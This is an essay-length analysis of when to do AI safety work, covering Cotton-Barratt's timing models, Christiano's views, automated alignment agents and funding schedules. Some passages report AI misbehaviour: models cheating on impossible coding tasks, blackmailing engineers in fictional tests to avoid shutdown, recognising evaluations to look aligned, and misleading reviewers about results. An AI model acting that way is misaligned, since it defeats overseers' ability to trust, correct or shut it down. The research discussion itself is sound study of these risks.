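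Alexander agreed that nobody could yet write a conscience for an AI built in 2075, but he proposed studying problems that many possible designs would share. One was "wireheading", in which a system that learns from rewards takes control of the reward signal and neglects its task. He thought it very likely that future AI would use learning from rewards or formal decision-making, so he expected research on both to apply to something. He compared this research to relativity, which people would be glad to have discovered already if they first built ships that could approach the speed of light in 2100 and had to travel faster than light by 2120.

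Alexander gave several reasons not to leave the work to later researchers, even though they will know the design. Tests on weaker systems might mislead them, because an AI that people can still switch off may have a good reason to cooperate that it loses once they can't. A human-level system might become superintelligent within months or days, too quickly for careful experiments. The problems might also take a long time to solve. Philosophers had spent 345 years on Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should decide what people do, without finding a fully general answer.

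### What the early work yielded

Alexander's 2015 essay can be tested fairly because he named three problems that he expected many kinds of AI to have. One of them, systems gaming their rewards, has clearly appeared. Developers now train models partly by reward, and the models sometimes find ways to earn it without doing the task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time when its coding task was impossible.

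His other two examples have held up less well. He worried that anyone could manipulate an AI by promising or threatening something enormous, as in Pascal's Wager. This has mattered little so far, because language models do not choose their actions by multiplying probabilities and payoffs. He also expected machines to take orders literally, so that an AI told to bring peace might destroy all life. Language models usually understand what people mean by a request, and getting them to act on that understanding is the harder problem. He did better than Turing did with the locked box, but one clear success in three is not a strong record.

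Work from the 2000s suffered more from its assumptions about design. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) recounts that researchers then pictured advanced AI as a rational agent that calculates which action has the highest expected value. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to build a safe superintelligence. He later described most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete. A commenter on *What just happened?*, a retrospective on alignment research, recalls that MIRI long planned to build such a system with a small team. Another replies that the plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve the underlying theory.

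Early accounts of what could go wrong with AI have lasted better than early designs for preventing it. Some of the early theory identified a real problem in a form that doesn't fit today's systems. Burden describes a result about an AI with an off switch. An AI that places too little value on being switched off resists, one that places too much provokes people into pressing the switch, and one that is indifferent takes large risks. The proof concerns an agent with an explicit scale of values, which nobody writes for a language model, but the worry about resistance still applies. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic found that leading models from several companies would blackmail engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down.

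Learning from human preferences is the clearest exception. Paul Christiano led the research for *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), according to METR's profile of him. In this method, people compare two examples of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to earn high scores from that model. OpenAI applied the method to language models, and ChatGPT, released about five years after the paper, relied on it. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a 2026 course, treats it as part of the standard way to turn a raw language model into a chatbot.

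Christiano defends starting early in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). He argues that it is hard to work productively on difficult alignment problems before putting basic solutions into practice. This is a case of serial depth, the consideration Ord trusted least. Christiano adds that most audiences are unmoved by the claim that an easy fix would fail to solve a speculative problem when nobody has tried the fix. That matches Ord's exception for early research that earns credibility.

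The method's wide use doesn't show how valuable the early start was. It made chatbots more useful and therefore easier to sell, so other researchers might have developed it a little later. It can also teach a system to give answers that merely look right to the people judging them.

The timing may explain why this solution lasted when earlier ones did not. Large neural networks began to outperform other methods in 2012, so researchers could see how advanced AI might be built. In 2016, before the transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) was invented, Christiano wrote that a large network with memory and attention might reach human-level ability through training by reward. Christiano (2026) says in *Returning to ARC* that this description still fits. One good guess doesn't show that such guesses are reliable, since people rarely return to the ones that failed. But it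 counts against the claim that nobody could have predicted the design. The best time to begin this research depended on when researchers could foresee the likely design, which was long before the date of the danger.

Other research from those years is still unfinished. In 2018, researchers proposed several ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In one, two AI systems debate a question and a person judges the exchange. Others break a hard task into smaller tasks that people can check. Eight years later, Bowkis and colleagues still regard this family of methods as a leading candidate, but they say it is unclear whether the methods work for the hardest parts of alignment research. Some of the smaller tasks would still need difficult judgement, they say, and nobody has a good way to recombine uncertain answers that depend on each other. The early start has helped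 researchers understand the problem better but has not yet produced a solution.

### Whether the past decade's effort went to the right things

Ord's recommendation to build capacity also produced results, though other people were recommending the same thing. Alexander complained in 2015 that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had earned ten times as much from a single fight as everyone in history had spent on AI risk. *Timeline of AI safety* lists a conference in Puerto Rico and an open letter on AI that same year. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area. In December 2025, more than 300 researchers attended a single meeting, the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025).

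Some of this growth had downsides. The same timeline lists the founding of OpenAI among the events that brought AI safety into the mainstream, and OpenAI later became one of the companies racing to build more capable systems. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* counts trusting OpenAI too much among the community's mistakes. Ord had warned that growth might change a movement's values, but counts of researchers or dollars don't measure that change.

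In 2026, a curator of the Effective Altruism Forum drew readers' attention back to Ord's article, cross-posted from the Global Priorities Project, after 12 years. The curator asked whether the community had allocated its resources correctly over the decade, or should have put more into funding, influence, general expertise, and its own size and cohesion. One reader accepted that the movement had been very successful but thought it still lacked the talent and power that big problems require, because other projects had repeatedly drawn people away from the work that made it grow. Another would have invested in recruitment like that of the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to choose meaningful careers over highly paid ones. A third based their answer largely on timelines, saying that people who expect AI soon dominate the discussion more than their arguments justify.

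These replies lean towards growth, but three comments from people with a stake in the movement are weak evidence. The historical record is more mixed. If every specialist had spent 2014 to 2024 recruiting, the 2017 research on human preferences would have come later or from someone else. But many people now working on alignment entered the field because others had already built it. Ord's scheme allows for both research and growth, provided that early researchers choose problems whose solutions others can build on. Such problems were much easier to identify in 2017 than in 2002.

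### Leaving the research to AI

Ord mentioned that better tools might make later research easier. Such tools arrived in 2026 as AI agents that do alignment research themselves, and they are now the best reason to put off some of that research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave a team of agents the open problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. People will face the same difficulty when they supervise systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents search for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth).

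| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human effort | Two researchers spent 7 days tuning four known methods | 28 researchers had up to 8 hours each to propose a method, with no chance to revise it |
| AI effort | Nine agents worked for 5 days | Five agents per failure worked for up to 2 days |
| Result | Agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor and a fully supervised strong model; the researchers closed 23% | Agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers tackled, after 6.4 hours on average |
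| Cost per agent-hour | About $22, including computing | About $4 for running the agent's model |
| Use on other models | No clear gain with a production model | Gains held in models up to 4.7 times as large |

Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At these rates, a million dollars buys about 6,700 hours of a researcher's time or 250,000 hours of an agent's, excluding the cost of the computers that train the models. The comparison favors the agents, because the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even so, a funder who postponed work on these particular failures in 2024 could now get far more of it for the same money.

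The agents can also work on models close to the frontier. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. After training on this data, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the fully trained version that Anthropic released. The training used about 2,400 examples, whereas Meta's Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

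Waiting for such help is a sound plan for problems with a reliable score. The agents in both studies succeeded by trying a method, seeing how it scored and trying again. Many parts of alignment have no such score. Researchers cannot safely give a possibly dangerous system the chance to cause a catastrophe and count how often it does, so they have to infer its behaviour from substitutes such as tests of honesty. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research on these questions could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AI doing the research is not trying to deceive them. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that people miss.

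Researchers can also go wrong when they combine the evidence. Suppose that ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, they could all be wrong one time in five. AI agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and the number of papers they produce would make those shared assumptions harder to notice.

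There is already some evidence of the problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems whose reports falsely persuaded reviewers that the systems had accomplished something, occasionally even when the reviewers were told to look for that exact type of cheating. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. They caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

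The timing is also uncertain. The same agents can speed up the research that makes AI more capable, and Chen and colleagues expect alignment to progress more slowly where feedback is harder to get. Their methods took half an hour to test, but a failure that appears only after an agent has worked for several days would take far longer to study. Someone who waits for AI to do alignment research cheaply is therefore relying on a long enough period when AI can do the work but is not yet dangerous.

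Early work may also affect how much the agents achieve. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that even a hopelessly incomplete line of research is useful if AI can later continue it. Without such a starting point, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. He is thinking of fields such as the mathematical theory of how agents make decisions, which human researchers might need decades to finish. On this argument, it no longer matters much how long the whole project would take, because people only have to take it far enough for AI to continue.

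The experiments partly support Nesov. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of published research that their agents read first, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement on sycophancy, down from 29.4%, though this compares only one run of each kind. On the same failure, 98% of the agents' methods built on an approach that people had published in 2023. But agents that began from an experienced researcher's new idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Wen and colleagues found that agents progressed faster when each started in a different direction, because agents left to themselves soon converged on a few ideas. An established body of research seems to help more than one extra suggestion. Neither study tested the kind of theory that Nesov wants to preserve, which has no score for agents to improve.

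Readers of his essay raised practical objections. One expected AI companies to control most of the computing power, so a line of research would continue only if their leaders respected it. Another replied that outside researchers could use the models that companies sell. A third thought that short timelines still cut the value of long-term research by a factor of about ten. Researchers could spend the same hours on systems that already exist, this reader argued, and a mistaken theory might mislead the AI. The risk from a mistaken theory is an example of the nearsightedness Ord describes, with AI repeating the error on a much larger scale.

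People can reduce that danger by prioritizing work that agents will need whichever theory is right. In both experiments, people chose the problem and decided how to measure success. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing measures of success is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research. Reliable tests for failures that nobody can yet measure are worth building early, because agents can't make much progress on those failures without them. It is safer to postpone further tuning of methods against the ten failures that already have good tests.

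### How much remains to be solved

Christiano thinks researchers are far from finished aligning AI. If he is right, it still matters which work they do early. He writes that today's systems take unintended actions to succeed at a task or appear to succeed. Developers can penalise the bad behaviour they observe, but a system may learn only to avoid being caught.

Tests can make a model look more aligned than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored as 0% misaligned on Anthropic's misalignment tests, but according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, this was because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Research on models' internal workings, which began before 2020 with networks that recognise images, helped to uncover the problem.

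Training has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) followed up the blackmail experiments. Training models on similar scenarios reduced the blackmail but did not improve their behaviour in separate audits, as *AI safety at the frontier* explains, and it made the original test less informative. Teaching models the reasons for good behaviour carried over better. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a related approach, which adds many documents about how AI systems behave partway through a model's training. Whether the documents described good or bad behaviour made no substantial difference in realistic tests.

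Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will fail before AI is superhuman across the board. By failure he means that nobody could get competitive work out of such a system without it taking over. A critic of his essay thought he was too optimistic, because current methods do not align even current models. Christiano replied that developers could push those methods much harder than they do, and that a takeover might also happen because they applied workable methods badly. Developers who did that would need more care and effort, and a new theory would not help them.

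He wants an alternative ready in case the methods themselves fail. He expects that slowing AI down at that point would gain months or years, not decades, and that people would spend much of that time on emergencies. AI would help, but its conceptual work might still be poor, and people might not be able to check it quickly enough to trust it. He also doubts that seeing exactly how the methods fail will suggest a replacement. If he is right, the case for waiting is weaker, because later researchers will have less of an advantage than Ord's point about nearsightedness suggests.

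In his own research at the Alignment Research Center, he tries to explain, step by step, why a neural network behaves as it does and to use the explanation to predict what it will do in new situations. He gives this work about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that the next few years of it might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. He was recruiting for the centre at the time, and nobody can check these numbers. But he also expects that, if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, early enough for other researchers to move to something else and benefit from the change.

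## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Some work on AI risk helps mainly if advanced AI arrives within a few years, and some helps only if it takes decades. A researcher could spend this year testing safeguards for current models or teaching students who might lead research teams in 2040, but may not have time for both. Dividing effort in proportion to the chance of each outcome gives too little to early arrival, because people will have many more years to prepare if AI arrives late.

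### What one more hour of work is worth

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared "AI soon" (roughly human-level AI within 20 years) with "AI later" (20 to 70 years away). He weighed the lower chance of an early arrival against the smaller amount of work done by then.

His model starts from the fact that nobody knows how hard it is to make AI safe. Suppose a solution is equally likely to take 10 to 100 researcher-years, 100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, or 10,000 to 100,000. Each tenfold increase in work then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 100 researcher-years to 1,000 takes 900 more, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 9,000 more for the same gain. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, *x*:

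chance of success = *a* + *k* ln(*x*)

where *a* and *k* are constants. One more researcher-year therefore adds about *k*/*x*. In the example, that is 0.011 percentage points if the total is 1,000 researcher-years, and a tenth as much if it is 10,000. The total includes everything people will do before AI arrives, as well as what they have done so far.

For each period, let *p* be the probability that AI arrives then, *n* the relevance of work done now, and *r* the total work that people will have done by then. An extra hour is worth *p* × *n* / *r*, so

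value of soon work / value of later work = (*p* soon / *p* later) × (*n* soon / *n* later) × (*r* later / *r* soon)

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to guess each ratio. Their median guesses were that AI soon was 0.22 times as likely as AI later, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to AI soon as to AI later, and that AI later would receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so by these guesses an extra hour spent on AI soon was worth about three times as much as one spent on AI later.

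Eight people guessed the probabilities and five guessed each of the other ratios, and their guesses varied widely. Combining the lowest guess for each ratio gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives more than 150. The answer also assumes that success depends on the logarithm of work, and it could change substantially if success depended on work in some other way.

### When work attracts more work

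This direct-work model assumes that an extra hour of work today doesn't affect how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt thought that was wrong, so he also built a growth model in which work attracts more work. In that model, if someone raises the total work done so far on a problem by 1%, then until AI arrives the total stays 1% higher than it would otherwise have been.

Because success depends on the logarithm of the total, an extra 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is large or small. The date of arrival therefore drops out of the calculation. An extra hour matters more on a problem with little past work, *h*, because it is a larger percentage of the total:

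value of soon work / value of later work = (*p* soon / *p* later) × (*h* later / *h* soon)

The median guess was that people had done three times as much work on AI later as on AI soon. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so an hour on AI later was worth about one and a half times as much as an hour on AI soon.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the models. The growth model overstates the value of later work because, in it, the field grows exponentially without levelling off. He concluded that the two kinds of work were broadly similar in value, so an unusually good opportunity in one often beats a typical opportunity in the other. He also thought people preparing for a late arrival should concentrate on attracting others, since most of the value of their work came from growth.

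### The same models in 2026

The table compares his medians with an illustrative set of inputs for 2026. The new probabilities come from Ord's forecast for Forethought, which gives a 20% chance of arrival in the first five years and 70% in the following 95. The relevance ratio is the 2015 figure. The total-work ratio assumes that the field grows by 20% a year and compares arrival after 3 years with arrival after 15, roughly the middle of each period on Ord's forecast. That rate is within the 10–25% that Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives for the past growth of the effective altruism community. The past-work ratio is based on a guess that people have done equal amounts of work on each problem.

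| | 2015 medians | Illustrative 2026 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| "Soon" | within 20 years | within 5 years |
| "Later" | 20 to 70 years | 5 to 100 years |
| Probability, soon to later | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Relevance, soon to later | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total work, later to soon | 10 | 8.9 |
| Past work, later to soon | 3 | 1 |
| Direct-work model | 3.3 in favour of soon | 3.8 in favour of soon |
| Growth model | 0.66, which favours later | 0.29, which favours later |

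The probability ratio looks stable only because "soon" now means within 5 years instead of within 20. Ord gives at least 50% to the first 20 years and at most 40% to the 50 years after that. With the original 20-year boundary, the ratio would be at least 1.25, up from 0.22. But that boundary would put a quick fix for today's models in the same group as a new research field, so it would be little help to someone choosing between them.

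The probabilities would have to change a lot to reverse either result. With the other inputs fixed, work aimed at early arrival is better under the direct-work model whenever the chance of AI within five years is above about 6%, but under the growth model only when that chance is above 45%. For anyone whose estimate falls between those figures, as Ord's does, the answer depends on why the field grows.

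Money for AI safety has recently grown much faster than 20% a year. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose giving adds up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are rough because some grants appear twice, two funders have no figure for 2025, and the largest item for 2026 also covers other catastrophic risks. Some of the new money has little to do with earlier safety work. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, expects to give $250 million, and its wealth is a large stake in OpenAI. That fits the direct-work model, because the money would have come without the earlier safety work.

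Other growth does build on earlier funding. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) helped start the safety organisation Redwood Research and gave it $36 million in November 2025. Without the first grants, Redwood would not have existed to receive the later one.

The growth rate also affects the direct-work model, whose result falls from 3.8 to 1.3 at 10% a year and rises to 6.2 at 25%. Assuming a single rate also gives too much weight to worlds where the field becomes enormous. A comment in the forum thread *how much to optimize for the short timelines scenario* gives the example of a field that has a 50% chance of becoming 10,000 times larger and a 50% chance of staying about the same size. On average the field becomes about 5,000 times larger, but an extra hour of work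 loses only half its expected value, because the field may well stay small. If the 2026 inputs include a 50% chance that growth stops now, the direct-work result falls from 3.8 to about 1.4.

### Dividing a team's time

A ratio of 3.8 applies only to the next hour of work, so it does not mean that everyone should prepare for an early arrival. As more people switch to the early problem, each further hour on it adds less. The best division makes an extra hour worth the same on either problem.

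Suppose that 100 researchers expect AI after either 5 years or 15, with Ord's probabilities of 20% and 70% for the two periods. They have 500 researcher-years to divide now. If AI has not arrived after 5 years, they will all turn to the later problem and give it another 1,000. If they spend *s* researcher-years on the early problem, and present work is equally relevant to both, the best division satisfies

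0.2 / *s* = 0.7 / (1,500 − *s*)

The present team should spend about 333 researcher-years, or two-thirds of its time, on the early problem, even though early arrival is only two-sevenths as likely as late arrival. If the team divided its time in proportion to probability, it would spend 111 researcher-years on the early problem, and the later one would eventually get 1,389. If other people were going to bring the later problem's total to 1,750 researcher-years after the first five years, the team should spend all its time on the early problem.

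Recruitment lowers the share of effort that should go to the early problem. If an hour spent now finding and training people produces ten hours of later work, the early problem should get only about 133 of the 500 researcher-years. Ord once thought an hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours. Work that serves both problems raises the early problem's share, because a team can spend more time on the early problem without neglecting the later one. One example is the unfinished research that Nesov, in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, would leave for AI to continue.

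### What preventing a takeover would be worth

In Cotton-Barratt's models, a solution is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill drop this assumption in Forethought's note on short timelines. They estimate leverage, meaning how much a given effort would improve the outcome if AI arrived at a given time, regardless of how likely that time is. They compare three dates by which AI might do all the work of AI research and development.

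| Date | Who probably leads | What the world is like |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | A current leading US company | Much as in early 2026, with no binding international agreements on such AI and very rapid progress once AI takes over the research |
| End of 2035 | Probably a US company or government project, but possibly China | Governments and businesses have had nearly a decade to get used to present-day AI, and progress is probably less sudden |
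| End of 2045 | The US or China, with about equal chances | AI is part of ordinary economic life, and safety researchers may be able to use large numbers of human-level AI workers |

They also separate two ways of improving the long-term future: preventing AI from taking over, and making the future better if it doesn't, for instance by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power.

benefit of preventing a takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of a future without one

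benefit of improving the future = improvement in its value × chance of avoiding a takeover

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of a future without a takeover by multiplying four probabilities: the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, of avoiding other catastrophes such as war or engineered pandemics, of having enough people with good values in power, and of avoiding later failures of moral reflection or bargaining.

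| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both put the value of preventing a takeover highest in 2035. They worried most about concentration of power if AI arrived sooner, and about the influence of authoritarian countries, especially China, if it arrived later. Preventing a takeover in 2035 is worth 29% more than in 2027 by Taylor's estimate and 54% more by MacAskill's. So someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in 2035 would do more good in 2027 only if they could cut it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points then.

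Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would meet that condition. But nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on safety by the end of 2027, because there would be too little time to train researchers or build organisations. Forethought therefore advises funders who want to prevent a takeover to focus on dates nearer 2035, when they might also be able to pay for AI workers. It tentatively recommends still later dates, such as 2045, for people trying to improve a future without a takeover, because their work has value only if there is no takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely if AI comes later.

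Comparing early and late work still requires multiplying leverage by the probability of arrival at each date. On Taylor's figures, a 1.5-point reduction in 2027 is worth slightly more than a 1-point reduction in 2035 (1.5 × 0.21 = 0.32, compared with 1 × 0.27 = 0.27). But if arrival around 2035 is twice as likely as arrival around 2027, the work aimed at 2035 is worth more overall.

The authors call the note rough and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 highest. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which would make success in 2035 worth about 75% more than in 2045 instead of the stated 93%. Taylor's values are also three to five times MacAskill's. Their general point, that preventing a takeover is worth less if the future is likely to go badly for other reasons, does not depend on these numbers.

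The advice to funders may also need to change as more money arrives. Smith reports an estimate that new wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, if both companies go public as planned and donors spend a tenth of the assets each year. That money would be spread across all causes, but even a small share would multiply present spending on AI safety. An ordinary donor's dollar might then achieve little in 2035, unless AI workers can put far more money to use than human researchers.

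### Reasons to favour early or late dates

One reason to concentrate on early arrival is that it is more predictable, since AI that comes soon will probably resemble today's and come from the same companies. Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that plans for an early arrival are easier to abandon. If AI takes longer than expected, there will be time to make new plans, but people who prepared only for a late arrival may not be able to catch up. The exception is work that has to start early to succeed, such as building a movement.

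Influence may also be greatest now. Many people concerned about AI safety work at or with the leading companies, and they would probably have less say in a project run by a government or based in China. The forum thread *what considerations influence whether i have more influence* adds that a war or another catastrophe could ruin long-term plans before AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt treated this risk as a reason to discount work whose benefits come late.

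The case for directing effort at late arrival rests mainly on the growth and learning that Ord described in 2014. Junior staff would have time to become senior officials, and researchers would understand the problem better. Detailed public analysis of some of the dangers that worry Forethought, such as AI-assisted coups, began only in the past few years. Delaney notes that a later US administration may also be more willing to regulate AI than the present one.

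Neglect is usually a reason to focus on early arrival, since fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. But a contributor to the thread on influence pointed out that the problem could also be neglected if AI arrived very late. If AI progress stalled for decades, people might lose interest in the subject and dismiss those who had warned about it. The growth assumed in the direct-work model would then not happen.

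A high risk from early arrival can be a reason to focus on either the early or the late case. Delaney argues that someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely overall may expect most of the danger to come from unusually early arrival, and should concentrate there. Someone who thinks catastrophe very likely may see a real chance of survival only if AI arrives late, and so focus on that case. These conclusions are consistent if effort makes the most difference when the outcome is close to even, as in an election. In a simple model of this idea, the effect of extra work is proportional to the risk times the chance of avoiding it. Someone who puts the risk at 60% for early arrival and 5% for late arrival should then expect work on the early case to achieve about five times as much (0.24 against 0.0475). If the estimates are instead 99% and 70%, work on the late case achieves about 21 times as much.

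Delaney thinks the reasons to focus on early dates are slightly stronger and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of a person's forecast. On Ord's forecast, that is around 2033, five years before his median. Planning around one date is simpler than weighing every date by its probability and leverage, but it could lead people with very different skills to choose the same plan. Delaney recognises this and recommends that staff at AI companies concentrate on very early arrival and high-school students on late arrival, even when they agree about the probabilities. A reader suggested giving specific projects a rough score for each range of dates, which would also show which ones are useful whenever AI arrives.

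### Whether people lean too far one way

Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for an early arrival, and that people already working on AI safety may do too little to prepare for a late one. He is less sure of the second claim because it is hard to see everything the safety community does. Delaney suggests measuring how that community divides its effort. Until someone does, the evidence is indirect.

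Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, does stress early dates. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it warns that transformative AI may arrive soon and describes giving more money and making decisions faster. Its commitments to technical safety, security and building the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 (the 2025 figure is from Manifund). But a funder can give quickly to projects that take years. Coefficient Giving also pays for training, mentoring and career advice, and in September 2026 it invited people to found new safety organisations. The Astralis Foundation, another funder, planned to give about $100 million in 2026. Its priorities include building expertise in AI safety in Asia, including China, which is more valuable if AI arrives late, according to Forethought's note.

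It can also be right to devote more effort to early dates than their probability would suggest. In the example of the 100 researchers, two-thirds of present effort went to the less likely outcome. To show that the safety community puts too much effort into early dates, a critic would need evidence that it is missing opportunities for growth, or that its early work achieves little.

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suspected a bias the other way. People like problems that are close and concrete, but they also hate looking foolish, and someone who spends 20 years preparing for an unlikely early arrival will probably appear to have wasted them. He thought this fear was the stronger influence and that the field needed more work on early dates. The fear may have less effect now that many colleagues expect AI soon. Missed dates could do more damage, though, because the public might dismiss the whole field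 if several well-known forecast dates passed without AI arriving.

The evidence on governments supports the first half of Ord's view more clearly. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* considers it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and judges the strategies of the EU and its member states too fragmented for what is at stake. This criticises their preparation as a whole, so it doesn't show that they favour late dates. Ord told Wiblin that governments should protect against early AI while also building treaties and institutions that take many years, and a fragmented strategy is unlikely to do either well.

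Some governments have started, including Britain, whose AI Security Institute runs an alignment research programme with more than £27 million from public and private backers. Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, told Smith that government safety institutes had struggled to keep their staff. He thinks charities should pay for expertise before governments are ready to regulate, partly because regulators could later hire the people the charities train.

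The choices of governments and the safety community affect each other. In the direct-work model, a government's work counts towards the total just as a charity's does. If governments largely ignore the next five years, less total work will go into early arrival, and each extra hour from other people will be worth more. Some of the safety community's emphasis on early dates may therefore be a reasonable response to governments neglecting them, and it should decline if governments begin to prepare.

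## Deciding how much to spend each year

Donors can save money for later years, unlike researchers' working hours. Invested money grows, so a fund that waits can pay for more research in total if AI does not arrive first. The forecast date of AI's arrival therefore affects how fast a fund should spend, as well as how it should divide its grants between work meant for early arrival and work meant for late arrival.

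### A fund that can save

In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Michael Dickens checked this reasoning with a simple model. He treated all donors to AI safety as a single donor who decides once a decade how much to spend on research and invests the rest. The donor doesn't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. If the donor has paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, people survive and can use the remaining money for other good purposes. Otherwise, everyone dies and the remaining money is worthless.

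| Median date of AGI | Best spending, as a share of the fund |
|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 2050 | a peak of about 3% a year |
| 100 years away | nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

If AGI is expected sooner, the fund should spend faster, as most people would guess. Dickens did not rely on that guess alone, because people have poor intuitions about compound growth. The fund's spending slows again in the decades after the median date, because in this model a long wait suggests that AGI is still far off.

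The direction of these results is more reliable than the percentages. In an earlier version of the model, Dickens gave no value to money left over after AGI, and the fund spent much more each decade. Under some conditions it spent everything at once. The model also assumes that money turns into research instantly. Founding a research field takes about ten years, so a fund that spent nothing for 50 years would have no researchers to pay when it began spending.

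A reader asked what would happen if people were the scarce resource. Dickens supposed that the field had 1% of the workers it needed, that recruitment made it grow by 20% a year, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. The best plan was for everyone to recruit until 2050 and only then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. This plan leaves a 50% chance that AGI arrives before any research starts. It makes sense only because such a small field would almost certainly fail if AGI came early, whatever its members did. Dickens was not sure he had modelled this case correctly.

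### Research, influence and the chance of success

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model of a single fund with $4 billion to spend. The fund can buy research, which includes technical knowledge and skilled people, or influence over the companies developing AI. Both have diminishing returns. Doubling a year's spending makes the stock of research grow only 1.23 times as fast, and influence only 1.15 times as fast. Research also loses about 3% of its value a year, and influence loses half in less than three years as new companies take the lead. Influence also becomes more expensive as more groups compete for it.

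Research and influence together make up the fund's preparedness, *S*. If AGI arrives when preparedness is *S*, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

where *S*₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance and *l* sets how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped. It is nearly flat when preparedness is very low, steep in the middle and flat again near certainty. Cook and Corlouer looked for the spending schedule that gives the best chance of success, averaged over all the dates when AGI might arrive. They used optimal control, a branch of mathematics for choosing a whole path of decisions over time.

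The table shows the average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean that the chance of success would have been 25%, 10% or 4% if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

They estimated that donors concerned about AI were then spending at most 3% a year of the money they had for it, which is lower than every figure in the table.

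A harder problem calls for more spending now if the median forecast for AGI is 2030, but less if it is 2050. This is because the chance of success rises slowly with preparedness at first, then faster towards the middle of the curve. In the hard case, one more unit of preparedness in 2022 raises the chance of success by about 0.19 percentage points, compared with 1.25 points in the middle of the curve. A fund with decades to spare can let its money grow and then buy enough preparedness to reach the steep part. In the easy case, the fund gains little by saving because it is already close to the steep part, where a unit adds 3.75 points now and at most 5 later. A fund that expects AGI in 2030 has no time to save, however hard the problem is.

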